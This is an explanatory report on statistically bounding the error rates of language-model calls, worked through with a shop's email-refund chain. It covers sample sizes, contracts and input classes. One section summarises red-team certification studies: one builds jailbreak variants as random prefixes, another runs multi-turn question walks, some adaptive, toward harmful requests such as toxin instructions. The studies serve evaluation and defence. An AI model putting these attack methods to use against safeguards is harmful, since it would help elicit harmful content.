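# Error-rate guarantees for language-model calls and chains of calls

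## What is an error-rate bound for a language-model call?

An error-rate bound for a language-model call is an upper limit on the probability that the call fails. In such a call, a program inserts data into a prompt template, sends the resulting prompt to a large language model, and acts on the text the model generates in reply. Many programs now do this where a programmer would once have written explicit rules. For example, a shop might claim that the call that sorts its incoming mail mislabels at most 2% of short English emails. Anyone relying on that bound needs to know what counts as a mislabelled email, which emails the claim covers, and how much testing supports it.

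Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 language-model calls in 40 popular open-source agentic systems (programs in which a model makes some of the decisions about what to do next). They found that 48% of the model outputs either determined which operations the program ran or ran as code themselves. Of those outputs, 73% never reached a person, so a wrong one usually leads to a wrong action before anyone has read it.

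### Components, chains and an example

In this report, an error rate applies to a component, which is one language-model call with a fixed prompt template, model version, settings and output parser (the code that turns the reply into data the program can use). Changing any of these creates a new component, whose error rate may differ. For a full service, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) adds document retrieval, filters, caching and the routing of requests between servers to this list. A chain is several components in which the output of one becomes input to the next.

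An online shop might handle customer emails with a chain of three calls. Each call has a failure criterion, a rule for which outputs count as errors.

| Call | Task | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort | Label the email as refund request, delivery question, complaint or other | The label differs from the one that the shop's written sorting rules prescribe |
| 2. Extract | Return the order number and the amount claimed | Either value differs from what the email states, or the call invents a value that the email does not contain |
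| 3. Decide | Approve or refuse the refund, given the extracted values, the order record and the refund policy | The decision differs from what the policy prescribes for the values that the call received |

Each call is evaluated on the input it actually received, so call 3 can be correct even when the customer gets the wrong answer. This happens if call 2 misreads €19 as €190 and call 3 applies the policy correctly to €190. The customer's answer depends on the whole chain, and bounding the chain's error rate takes further work.

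An input class is a set of inputs that the program can recognise before it makes the call, and for which the shop states a separate error rate. The shop's mail has three input classes: short English emails, emails in other languages, and emails whose content is in a scanned attachment. For call 2, a blurred photograph of a receipt is a different problem from a typed order number, so a single error rate for both would not describe either accurately.

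### Two sources of randomness

Even fully deterministic software needs a failure probability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that a program that has failed on some input will fail on it again until somebody repairs the fault, but nobody knows when an input of that sort will next arrive. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes the usual model, an urn in which each ball is a possible input and some balls make the program fail. The randomness comes only from the draw, since the program is fixed. The mix of balls represents the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs that a component meets in use.

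A language model can also give different replies to the same prompt. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much that choice favours the most likely fragments. At temperature 0 the software should always pick the most likely fragment, so the reply should never change, but in practice it still can. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and the smaller llama3.1-8b in about 9%. These figures measure variation, not error, because two differently worded replies can carry the same label.

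Servers cause part of the variation in a model's outputs. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), a server processes many users' requests in batches whose size varies with the load, so identical requests do not go through identical arithmetic. Tiny rounding differences can then change which fragment the model chooses, and every later fragment depends on that choice. Google describes its own models' outputs as only mostly deterministic, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes. A firm that runs a model on its own machines can remove this variation, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Customers of a hosted model seldom have that option, and with some models they cannot even set the temperature.

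*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such numerical variation has little effect on fragments whose probability is near 0 or 1 and a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that call 1 will give a plain refund request the same label on every run but may change its label for an email that is half complaint and half delivery question. An average success rate can hide such changes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs in which GPT-5, which has no temperature setting, wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

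### One error rate, two very different components

A single formula covers both sources. For an input x, let P(failure | x) be the probability that a run of the component on x fails. The error rate is the average of this quantity over the inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs under the operational profile D:

p = E_{x∼D} [ P(failure | x) ]

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. For a deterministic program, P(failure | x) is always 0 or 1, so p is the share of traffic on which the program fails.

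Two components can have the same p but fail in different ways. Suppose sorter A has a 1% chance of mislabeling any email on each run, whatever the email contains. Sorter B always mislabels emails that mention two orders, which make up 1% of the mail, and no others. If the shop tests each sorter on 10,000 fresh emails, one run per email, it will see about 100 failures either way and cannot tell A from B. Running one email a hundred times would show the difference, because A fails about once and B fails either every time or never. If A mislabels a customer's email, sending it again will almost certainly work. If B mislabels it, B will do so on every attempt, so neither repetition nor a majority vote over several runs helps that customer.

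The law of total variance quantifies this difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already made the same split. If a failure scores 1 and a success scores 0, the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both sorters. All of it is prediction variance for A and data variance for B.

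Real components lie somewhere between, and some evidence suggests that rare failures are closer to B. Kim and colleagues took templates of school arithmetic problems, generated roughly 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and ran three small models on them. In one template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. gpt-oss-20b-low repeatedly computed 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24, and the value 2/7 accounted for about 82% of its failures on that template. In other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 81% of those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Taking a majority vote over more runs made the failures more concentrated, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves persistent ones.

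It is unclear how far this carries over to customer emails. Arithmetic templates have only a handful of slots where a bad value can occur, and Kim and colleagues could report only the model-template pairs that produced enough failures to count. Wang found that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise on common benchmarks. But he compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancels much of the difficulty the models share, so we can infer little from his result about how one component's failures are spread over its inputs.

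### Observed rate, true rate, bound and confidence

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 short English emails at random from its mail, runs call 1 once on each, and finds 10 wrong labels. This test involves four quantities that people routinely confuse.

The observed error rate in the finished test is 10/1,000, or 1.0%. The true error rate is the p of the formula above, and it depends on the component and the mail. The shop never observes it directly. It could be 0.7% or 1.5%, and a second sample of 1,000 emails would probably give a different observed rate even if the true rate stayed the same. An upper bound is a number that the shop calculates from the test so that the true rate is unlikely to exceed it. With 10 failures in 1,000 independent trials, the standard binomial calculation gives a bound of about 1.7% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the same 10 failures give a bound of about 2.0%,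 because the shop is demanding stronger evidence about the same component.

Confidence is the easiest of the four to misunderstand, because it describes the procedure and not the component. Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993) explain in *Planning and Certifying Software* that someone who uses the method often will make true claims at least 95% of the time. This does not make any one claim true with probability 95%, because a particular bound is either right or wrong. If a thousand teams each tested a component this way and published a 95% bound, at most about 50 of the bounds should be too low, and no team could tell from its own test whether its bound was one of them.

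Specialists also misread these bounds. *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, by Hamlet, Mason and Woit, considers a component with a stated reliability better than 1 − 10⁻⁴ per execution at 99% confidence, and takes this to mean that the component has at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing within 10,000 trials. This cannot be right, because a component whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent runs. The 99% describes how often the testing method yields a true bound, and the 10⁻⁴ describes how often the component fails, so together they do not imply a 99% chance of 10,000 runs without a failure.

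The difference between an estimate and a bound can decide whether a system goes live. Zhao imagines a customer-support service that its owner will accept only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and a bound of 2.9%. The owner should not accept the service on this evidence, even though the estimate is below 2.5%. The tests don't show that the service is too unreliable either, and a larger test might bring the bound under 2.5%. But Zhao points out that more tests reduce only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If the test emails do not resemble the real mail, or the person labeling them makes systematic mistakes, running ten times as many tests will bring the bound closer to an estimate that is itself wrong.

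### The standard form of a bound

A usable bound therefore has four parts:

> On class C, under operational profile D, the failure probability is at most p, with confidence 1 − δ.

In this sentence, p is the claimed upper limit on the unknown true error rate. δ is the share of cases in which the testing procedure may yield a false bound, so δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. The sentence also assumes that the component and the criterion for failure have been specified. For the shop, it might read, "On short English emails, in the mix that the shop received in September, the probability that call 1 assigns the wrong label is at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence."

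The profile D is the part that people most often leave out. Littlewood remarks that a software product's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at the next. A language model's error rate likewise depends on the mix of questions it receives, so the rate is meaningful only when that mix is specified. In results that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would see an error rate of about 13%, while a user with the reverse proportions would see about 41%.

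The bound also applies to a single call, while an operator may care more about a whole day of calls. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent, a component that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of handling 100 emails without a mistake.

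### Why engineers want such numbers

Other branches of engineering have long had figures of this kind. Hamlet and colleagues write that an electrical or mechanical part has a handbook data sheet that gives its function and the limits within which a designer may rely on it. Poore and colleagues note that hardware engineers can calculate a system's reliability from the reliabilities of its parts, or set a target for the system and divide the permitted failures among the parts. Entire systems have numerical requirements too. Littlewood cites a nuclear reactor protection system at Sizewell B in England, which was to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and an American air traffic control system with an expected downtime of no more than three seconds a year.

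Without a realistic failure rate for every part, a designer can end up improving the wrong one. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a software part A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C of 10⁻⁵. Engineers who have no number for the software sometimes enter an absurdly small one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to be the only weak point. But if the evidence for A supports no failure rate lower than 10⁻², then A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ (assuming that they fail independently). That is ten times the rate for C, so the designer should improve A or B first. Ashmore does not ask for a precise figure, since one that is right to within a factor of ten would be enough to make the correct choice.

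The shop's designer is in the same position with three prompts in place of A, B and C. If call 2 misreads one scanned receipt in twenty, polishing the refund policy in call 3 is wasted effort, but the designer can't know that without error rates. It is less clear whether a prompt can have a data sheet with a stated tolerance, and if so, how small that tolerance can be. A mechanical part keeps its rating as long as its use stays within a tolerated range. Hamlet and colleagues stress that the failure rate of software depends on exactly which inputs arrive, and a component inside a larger system receives inputs that its developer never saw. Prompts have this difficulty too. Their output also varies from run to run, people may disagree about whether a reply is correct, and the model often belongs to a supplier who can replace it.

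## How can an error rate be specified for a class of inputs?

The standard form of a bound has a definite meaning only once the shop has written down exactly what the class C, the profile D and the failure criterion are. Without those definitions, two people can test the same call, get different failure rates and both be right.

### The parts of a specification

A specification begins with a class test, which is a rule that the program applies to an input before it makes the call. "Short English emails" is too vague to be a test because it leaves unclear whether a 250-word email is short, or whether an email in English with a French signature counts as English. Any rule works if the program can compute it from the email alone. Even a narrow class contains easy and difficult emails, so the specification also needs the operational profile within the class. The remaining parts are the failure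 criterion, the bound and the confidence level.

For call 2, which extracts the order number and the amount claimed, the shop might write:

| Part | Specification for call 2 |
|---|---|
| Component | Prompt template 7, one named model version, temperature 0, parser version 3 |
| Class test | The email has no attachment, its body has at most 200 words, and the shop's language detector returns "English" |
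| Operational profile | All emails from September that passed the class test and that call 1 labelled as refund requests, each counted once |
| Failure criterion | The order number differs in any character from the one in the email, or the amount differs by a cent or more. If the email lacks a value, only "not stated" is correct. If it claims refunds for several orders, only "several orders" is correct. A reply that the parser cannot read is a failure |
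| Bound | The failure probability is at most 1% |
| Confidence level | 95% |

The profile in this table depends on call 1. Call 2 receives everything that call 1 labels as a refund request, including some mislabelled complaints that contain no claim. If the shop improves call 1, the mix of inputs that reaches call 2 changes, and the shop has to check the 1% again even though call 2 itself has not changed.

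The failure criterion takes the most effort because it has to cover the awkward cases. A customer who writes only "my last order" has given no order number, so "not stated" is the right answer to that email, though it would be an error on most others. The contract format for AI agents in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) handles such cases with a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include a qualified abstention or an escalation to a person. Its five parts are the context and preconditions, the input domain, the acceptable outcomes, a grading procedure, and operating limits that several contracts can share. These cover the class test and the failure criterion, but the shop would still have to add the profile, the bound and the confidence level to get a claim that a test could refute.

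### One average or many classes

Suppose that 90% of the emails reaching call 2 are typed and 10% contain a scanned receipt, and that the call fails on 0.1% of the typed emails and 5% of the scans. The overall rate is the weighted average:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

In 10,000 emails, the shop would see about 9 failures among the 9,000 typed ones and 50 among the 1,000 scans. The overall rate of 0.59% is almost six times the rate for typed emails and less than an eighth of the rate for scans, which produce 85% of the failures.

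A marginal guarantee holds on average over all inputs. A bound of 0.6% on this call would be true as a marginal guarantee, but a customer who sends a photograph of a receipt would still face a 5% risk of an error. A class-conditional guarantee holds within each stated class, so it would give that customer the relevant number. It also still holds when the mix of inputs changes. If the shop starts asking for photographs and scans rise to 30% of the mail, the average error rate rises to 1.57%, although the component and both class rates are unchanged. The shop can calculate this in advance by putting the new weights into the formula if it knows the class rates, but it has to test again if it knows only the average.

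Each class needs its own evidence, which limits how many classes are practical. Bounding a class's error rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 test emails without a single failure. Three classes need about 900 graded emails, and splitting each class by the four labels of call 1 raises the total to about 3,600. A rare class may have too few emails. If the shop receives 200 emails a day and a class makes up 1% of them, collecting 300 takes five months, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

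Confidence that several bounds are all true can also be lower than confidence in each one. If three bounds each have 95% confidence, the procedure may yield three true bounds in as few as 85% of cases. To have 95% confidence in all three, the shop can test each at about 98.3% confidence, which requires still more emails.

The shop should also choose its classes before it looks at the results. Suppose a test of 1,000 emails turns up 10 failures, 8 of them in emails about gift cards. Giving gift-card emails their own class is sensible, but the shop can't then use the 2 failures left in the same sample to claim a bound for the remaining emails. Because it chose the classes after seeing the failures, the remaining emails will look more reliable than they are. Testing a fresh sample avoids this bias. I would split a class only where the failure rates probably differ by a large factor and the shop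 would treat the two groups differently, for example by sending all scans to a person.

### Behavioural contracts

Programmers have long specified what must be true before a component runs and what the component must then deliver. In design by contract, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer described in 1992, these are called the precondition and the postcondition. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that this makes components easy to combine, because the postcondition of one can establish the precondition of the next. For example, if call 2 must return an amount in euros, call 3 can be designed to receive one.

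Logicians write such a contract as a Hoare triple, {Pre} C {Post}, which means that if Pre holds before program C runs, Post holds when it finishes. A language model can't promise that much. The natural repair is to attach a probability:

P( Post holds afterwards | Pre held before ) ≥ 1 − p

An error rate for a class of inputs can be specified as a contract that states a probability of failure. The precondition includes the test for whether an input belongs to the class, and a failure is an output that violates the postcondition. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) traces this idea to work on programs that make random choices, beginning with Kozen in 1979. Like any error rate, the probability of failure is defined only for a stated operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use. Meyer's contracts did not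 need such a profile.

Leoveanu-Condrei built a software layer that applies such contracts to every language-model call. The layer checks the input's data type and then the preconditions before the model runs, and checks the postconditions after the model generates its output. When a check fails, the layer can prompt the model to try again with the error message included, up to a set number of attempts. Later attempts also include the earlier error messages so that the model doesn't repeat earlier mistakes. If every attempt fails, the program continues with either the raw output or a safe default of the right type.

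In the refund chain, falling back to the default "not stated" would send the email to a person, whereas falling back to the raw output might return an amount that has just failed its check. Weng and colleagues found that most model outputs in such programs never reach a person, so probably nobody would notice.

The layer's measure of reliability is the share of N independent runs in which all the checks pass. This is an observed rate, not a bound, and it measures only what the programmer thought to check. If the postcondition requires a positive amount with two decimals, €190.00 passes even if the customer wrote €19. Requiring the amount to appear in the email would catch this error but miss a call that picked the wrong one of two amounts. Leoveanu-Condrei simplifies the calculation by grouping the checks into families and multiplying the families' success rates as if they were independent,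 while acknowledging that they may not be. There is little reason to do this when the program can count the runs in which every check passed.

Some contracts contain no probabilities. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent, and a monitor evaluates both on the agent's sequence of tool calls. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A monitor can establish whether a given session has broken this contract, but not how often future sessions will.

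### (p, δ, k)-satisfaction

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposed a probabilistic contract for agents that act over many steps. A contract has preconditions on the starting state, invariants (conditions on the agent's behaviour), governance rules on matters such as spending and tool use, and recovery actions. Each invariant or governance rule is either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft one if it recovers soon enough. The paper withheld several formulas because of a patent claim, and Bhardwaj and his co-authors published them in the sequel after withdrawing the claim.

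At each step t, let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold and C_soft(t) the share of soft ones. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session with steps 0 to T if two statements are true whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

1. With probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step.
2. With probability at least p, whenever C_soft(t) falls below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or higher within k steps and before the session ends.

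Suppose a refund agent handles each email in ten steps. Its hard constraint is never to pay out more than the order total. It has five soft constraints, such as writing in the customer's language and quoting the order number. Let p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. The value of δ allows the agent to break one of the five soft constraints at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has k steps, here two, to repair at least one.

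"Hard" is a misleading word here. It means that a single violation makes the whole session count as a failure, but up to 5% of sessions may still contain one. A shop with 200 sessions a day could see ten overpayments daily from an agent that satisfies its contract. However, p implies a stricter requirement on each step. If steps fail independently, an agent needs a failure rate of about 0.5% per step to complete ten steps without a violation 95% of the time. Since each of the two statements may fail in 5% of sessions, the contract guarantees only that both hold in at least 90% of sessions.

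A single call has only one step, so the agent has no time to recover. The second statement then requires that, with probability p, at least a share 1 − δ of the soft constraints hold, and the definition becomes an ordinary postcondition with a probability attached. The recovery window is useful for agents with long sessions but adds nothing to a specification for call 2. The soft score also gives every constraint equal weight, so an impolite phrase lowers it as much as a missing order number does.

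*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same three letters differently. There, k is the number of consecutive observations over which the success rate must exceed p, and δ is an upper limit on a measure of behavioural drift. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves warn that some descriptions of the framework replace the second statement with a stricter condition that allows no recovery. A claim that an agent meets a contract "at (0.95, 0.2, 2)" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which definition applies.

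The definition also does not include a mix of tasks or a confidence level. Bhardwaj and colleagues include both in their separate definition of a certificate, which consists of a lower confidence bound on reliability, the assumptions behind the bound, and a scope. The scope covers the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the components are connected, and the certificate does not apply outside it.

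### Classes defined by a generator

One can also define a class by writing a program that generates inputs at random, as Kim and colleagues did with their templates of arithmetic problems, instead of a test that sorts existing emails. The generator fixes which prompts can occur, which defines the class, and how often each occurs, which defines the profile. It can produce as many independent samples as the tester has the resources to test, so the assumption of random sampling holds by construction.

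In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) used generators to study whether a model's answers become biased when a prompt mentions one demographic group and not another. They started from small sets of prompts that were identical except for the group, such as a request to complete a sentence about a profession for a man and the same request for a woman. A generator then drew a random prefix and put it in front of every prompt in the set. They bounded the probability that, for a randomly drawn prefix, a bias detector finds no bias in the model's answers to the set.

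They used three generators. The first joined random fragments of text. The second started from a well-known jailbreak (a text designed to make a model ignore its safety training), inserted instructions from other jailbreaks at random places, and occasionally replaced a fragment with a random one. The third added random noise to the model's internal numerical representation of the jailbreak, which requires access to the model's internals. For each prompt set and generator, the researchers drew 50 samples and computed a 95% confidence interval. The table shows the intervals averaged over 250 prompt sets about professions.

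| Model | Unbiased without prefix | Unbiased with the unmodified jailbreak | Interval, random prefixes | Interval, altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

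These models are old, but the table shows how strongly the failure rate depends on the class of inputs. Mistral-7B looks flawless on plain prompts but fails more than half the time on altered jailbreaks. GPT-4 resisted the unmodified jailbreak almost completely, but its average interval for the altered versions is only 80–96%, so a test with one fixed attack would have missed this weakness.

Even when none of the 50 sampled responses is biased, the method returns an interval of 93% to 100% for the probability of an unbiased response. No model can get a better result from 50 samples, so the certificates cannot distinguish a model that fails on 5% of prefixes from one that never fails. The bounds also apply to the detector's verdicts rather than to human judgements, and the two matched in 76% of cases.

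*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) extends this method to whole conversations. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from a harmful request, such as instructions for making a toxin, and 100 related but less harmful questions. The questions form a graph, with lines connecting pairs that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a random walk on this graph that never repeats a question. The framework bounds the probability that at least one of the model's answers in a conversation reveals the harmful content. GPT-4o grades the answers.

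The walk can follow several rules. In the simplest, the generator picks questions at random, ignoring the lines of the graph. With this rule, the generator also put a jailbreak in front of a question with probability 0.2 in the main experiments. A second rule follows the lines, so that each question leads naturally to the next, and a variant makes the walk end close to the harmful request. A third rule imitates an adaptive attacker by tending to move closer to the harmful request after the model answers and away from it after the model refuses.

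Wang and colleagues tested six models on 68 harmful requests, with 50 conversations for each combination of request and rule. On cybercrime, DeepSeek-R1 had a median interval of 72–94% under random questions with jailbreaks and 47–75% under plain walks along the graph. Claude Sonnet 4's interval was instead lower under random questions with jailbreaks, at 3–21%, than under walks that ended near the harmful request or under the adaptive attacker, both at 20–47%. No single rule was the hardest for every model, so a ranking of models may depend on the rule used to generate the conversations. Comparison is also harder under the adaptive rule because its next question depends on whether the model refused, so two models that refuse differently face different mixes of conversations.

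The main weakness of a generator is that its bound applies only to the inputs it generates. Nobody knows how often real users hold conversations like those in C3LLM, so a 72% lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 is not an estimate of harm in use. The shop could write a generator for emails that mention two orders, which are rare in its mail, and test call 2 on thousands of them within an hour. This would be a good way to find faults, but a 1% bound on generated emails would apply to real ones only if the templates captured how customers write, and the shop would need real emails to check that.

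### Criteria with more than one reading

A customer writes, "The lamp cost €19 and I paid €4 for postage. I want my money back." The amount claimed could be €19 or €23, and two careful graders could disagree without either making a mistake. Such disagreement limits how low an error rate any component can achieve on both readings.

Suppose two readings of the criterion, f₁ and f₂, each assign one correct answer to every email, and let D be the share of emails on which they differ. On each of those emails, a component can match at most one reading, so its error rates under f₁ and f₂ add up to at least D, and the larger is at least D/2. If 6% of emails mention postage in this ambiguous way, every component has an error rate of at least 3% under at least one reading. A component that always includes postage has an error rate of at least 6% under the reading that excludes it, and one that chooses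 by coin toss has an error rate of at least 3% under both.

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves this result for systems that learn from labels produced by a language model. Its example is a moderation rule that asks for a label of toxic or safe on each comment and doesn't mention sarcasm. On one reading, "That was a brilliant move, genius" is a personal attack, and on another it is safe because it contains no literal insult. If the source of the labels never reveals which reading is intended, collecting more labels doesn't reduce the unavoidable error. For an input with k admissible answers, that error is 1 − 1/k, or two thirds when there are three.

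The floor applies to the worse of the two readings. A component that happens to follow the reading the shop intends may make no errors of this kind, but the shop can't certify that until it has decided which reading it intends and told the graders.

Anahtarci also shows how to measure the ambiguity without knowing any correct answers. He counts an answer as admissible if a given model assigns it at least a chosen probability below one half, and D is then the share of inputs with two or more admissible answers. From N sampled inputs with an observed share D̂, the certified floor at confidence 1 − δ is

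½ × ( D̂ − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ),

or zero if this is negative. If 60 of 1,000 emails had two admissible answers, the floor at 95% confidence would be about 0.85%, well below the estimate of 3% because the sample is small.

So far the measurement has shown more about models than about criteria. When Anahtarci applied it to a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, one prompt gave a positive floor while a paraphrase of it gave zero. The two written-out readings he supplied also failed the condition that would have tied the certificate to consistent interpretations. He says that the result holds only for one model, prompt, threshold and set of inputs, and that a floor of zero doesn't prove a criterion is unambiguous. The shop can apply the inequality without this measurement by writing down two readings and counting the emails on which they differ.

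Ambiguity can lower measured accuracy by far more than a few percentage points. *PrepBench* (2026) compares how well models write data-preparation code from an original request and from a version with the ambiguities removed. Accuracy rose by 27 to 56 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.1-Codex gained the most, rising from about 29% to 85%. Much of the gain came from spelling out thresholds and how to aggregate the data. A tester who graded the original requests against one fixed answer would have blamed the model for errors caused largely by the ambiguous wording.

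The remedy is to find the ambiguous passages and rewrite them. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model translated each of 64 requirements for dialysis equipment into formal logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. Twelve requirements had more than one reading. Two of them set alarm thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 fell in both ranges. After a round of clarification guided by the solver, all the translations agreed. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the new wording is what the engineers intended, since a model can produce the same wrong reading every time. But a shop whose policy has one rule for orders "up to €50" and another for orders "from €50" would still benefit from running such a check before it grades any emails.

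### Classes that the program cannot recognise

The shop can test the claim "call 1 mislabels at most 1% of refund requests" by having people label a sample of emails and counting the errors among the true refund requests. This class-conditional error rate is useful for comparing two sorters. However, the program can't use it to decide whether to trust the label of a particular email, because the email's true class is unavailable at run time and call 1 is there to determine it. The same limit applies to emails in which the customer has misremembered the order number, because nothing in the text distinguishes them from other emails. It also applies to methods that adjust a call separately for each class, for example by making it abstain more often on difficult classes.

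Sometimes the available test for a class is imperfect. In the earlier mix, 10% of emails are difficult and fail 5% of the time, while the others fail 0.1% of the time. Suppose the test recognises only four out of five difficult emails. Out of 10,000 emails, 200 difficult ones are then classed as easy and cause 10 failures, in addition to the 9 from emails that are actually easy. The failure rate of the easy class is therefore 19 in 9,200, or 0.21%, about twice what a perfect test would give.

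This makes the bound weaker but not false. The class consists of whatever passes the test, so if the shop sorts its sample with the same test it runs in production, the measured rate already includes the stray emails. If a person sorts the sample by hand and a program sorts the live mail, the bound may not hold for the live mail, because the rate was measured on a different class. If the class test is itself a language-model call, the shop has to keep its version fixed too.

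### Senders who choose their inputs

Every rate so far is an average over a profile, but a fraudster doesn't draw emails from the shop's profile. Sorter B's error rate of 1% is correct for ordinary mail, but it mislabels every email about two orders. Someone who discovers this can send only such emails and make it fail every time. The specification gives no protection against this, even though every email passes the class test. Sorter A fails at random, so an attacker can't choose emails that make it fail more often, but one who can send 100 emails still has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

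Random sampling can't establish a bound that holds against any choice of input, because such a bound must cover the worst email in the class, which may never appear in the sample. The generator-based certificates don't establish one either. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their bounds describe average behaviour under their prefixes, not the worst case. The adaptive rule in C3LLM represents one kind of attacker, and covering a cleverer one would require a new generator and a new test.

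Where an attacker could gain money, the shop is therefore better off with a limit that doesn't depend on the model. A few lines of ordinary code can refuse any refund larger than the total on the order record. An attacker who fools call 2 can then still get a refund he isn't owed, but not one above that total.

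## How many tests does it take to certify a low error rate?

The number of test emails the shop needs depends mainly on how low an error rate it wants to claim. The calculations below assume that the emails are independent draws from the operational profile and that the grader never makes a mistake, which is a large assumption in practice.

### Tests without a failure

If a component's true failure rate is p, it handles one random email correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent emails with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A component that fails on 1% of emails has a 4.95% chance of handling 299 of them without a failure. A shop that claims "at most 1%" only after 299 tests without a failure will therefore make a false claim in fewer than 5% of cases, which is what 95% confidence requires.

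In general, a test without failures supports the bound p at confidence 1 − δ if

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed bound | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence | Time to collect the 95% sample at 200 emails a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5 months |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4 years |

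After n tests with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same two multiples for industrial safety software. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more tests, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

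### Tests with some failures

When failures occur, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound. It asks how high the true rate could be before a result as good as the observed one became too unlikely. For k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the formula becomes the zero-failure bound.

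Many people use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. It is unreliable at low rates because the number of failures is a small whole number with a lopsided distribution, which a symmetrical bell curve describes badly. With no failures, the observed rate and its standard error are both zero, so the formula gives a bound of 0% however many tests were run. With one failure in 300 tests, it gives 0.88%, while the exact bound is 1.57%. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 300 emails produces at most one failure about 20% of the time, and the formula then gives a bound below the true rate, so its real confidence is about 80% instead of 95%.

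A zero-failure test needs the fewest trials to support a given bound, but it rejects many good components. The next table shows five test plans for a 1% bound at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Emails needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
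| 10 | about 1,690 | 77% | nearly 100% |

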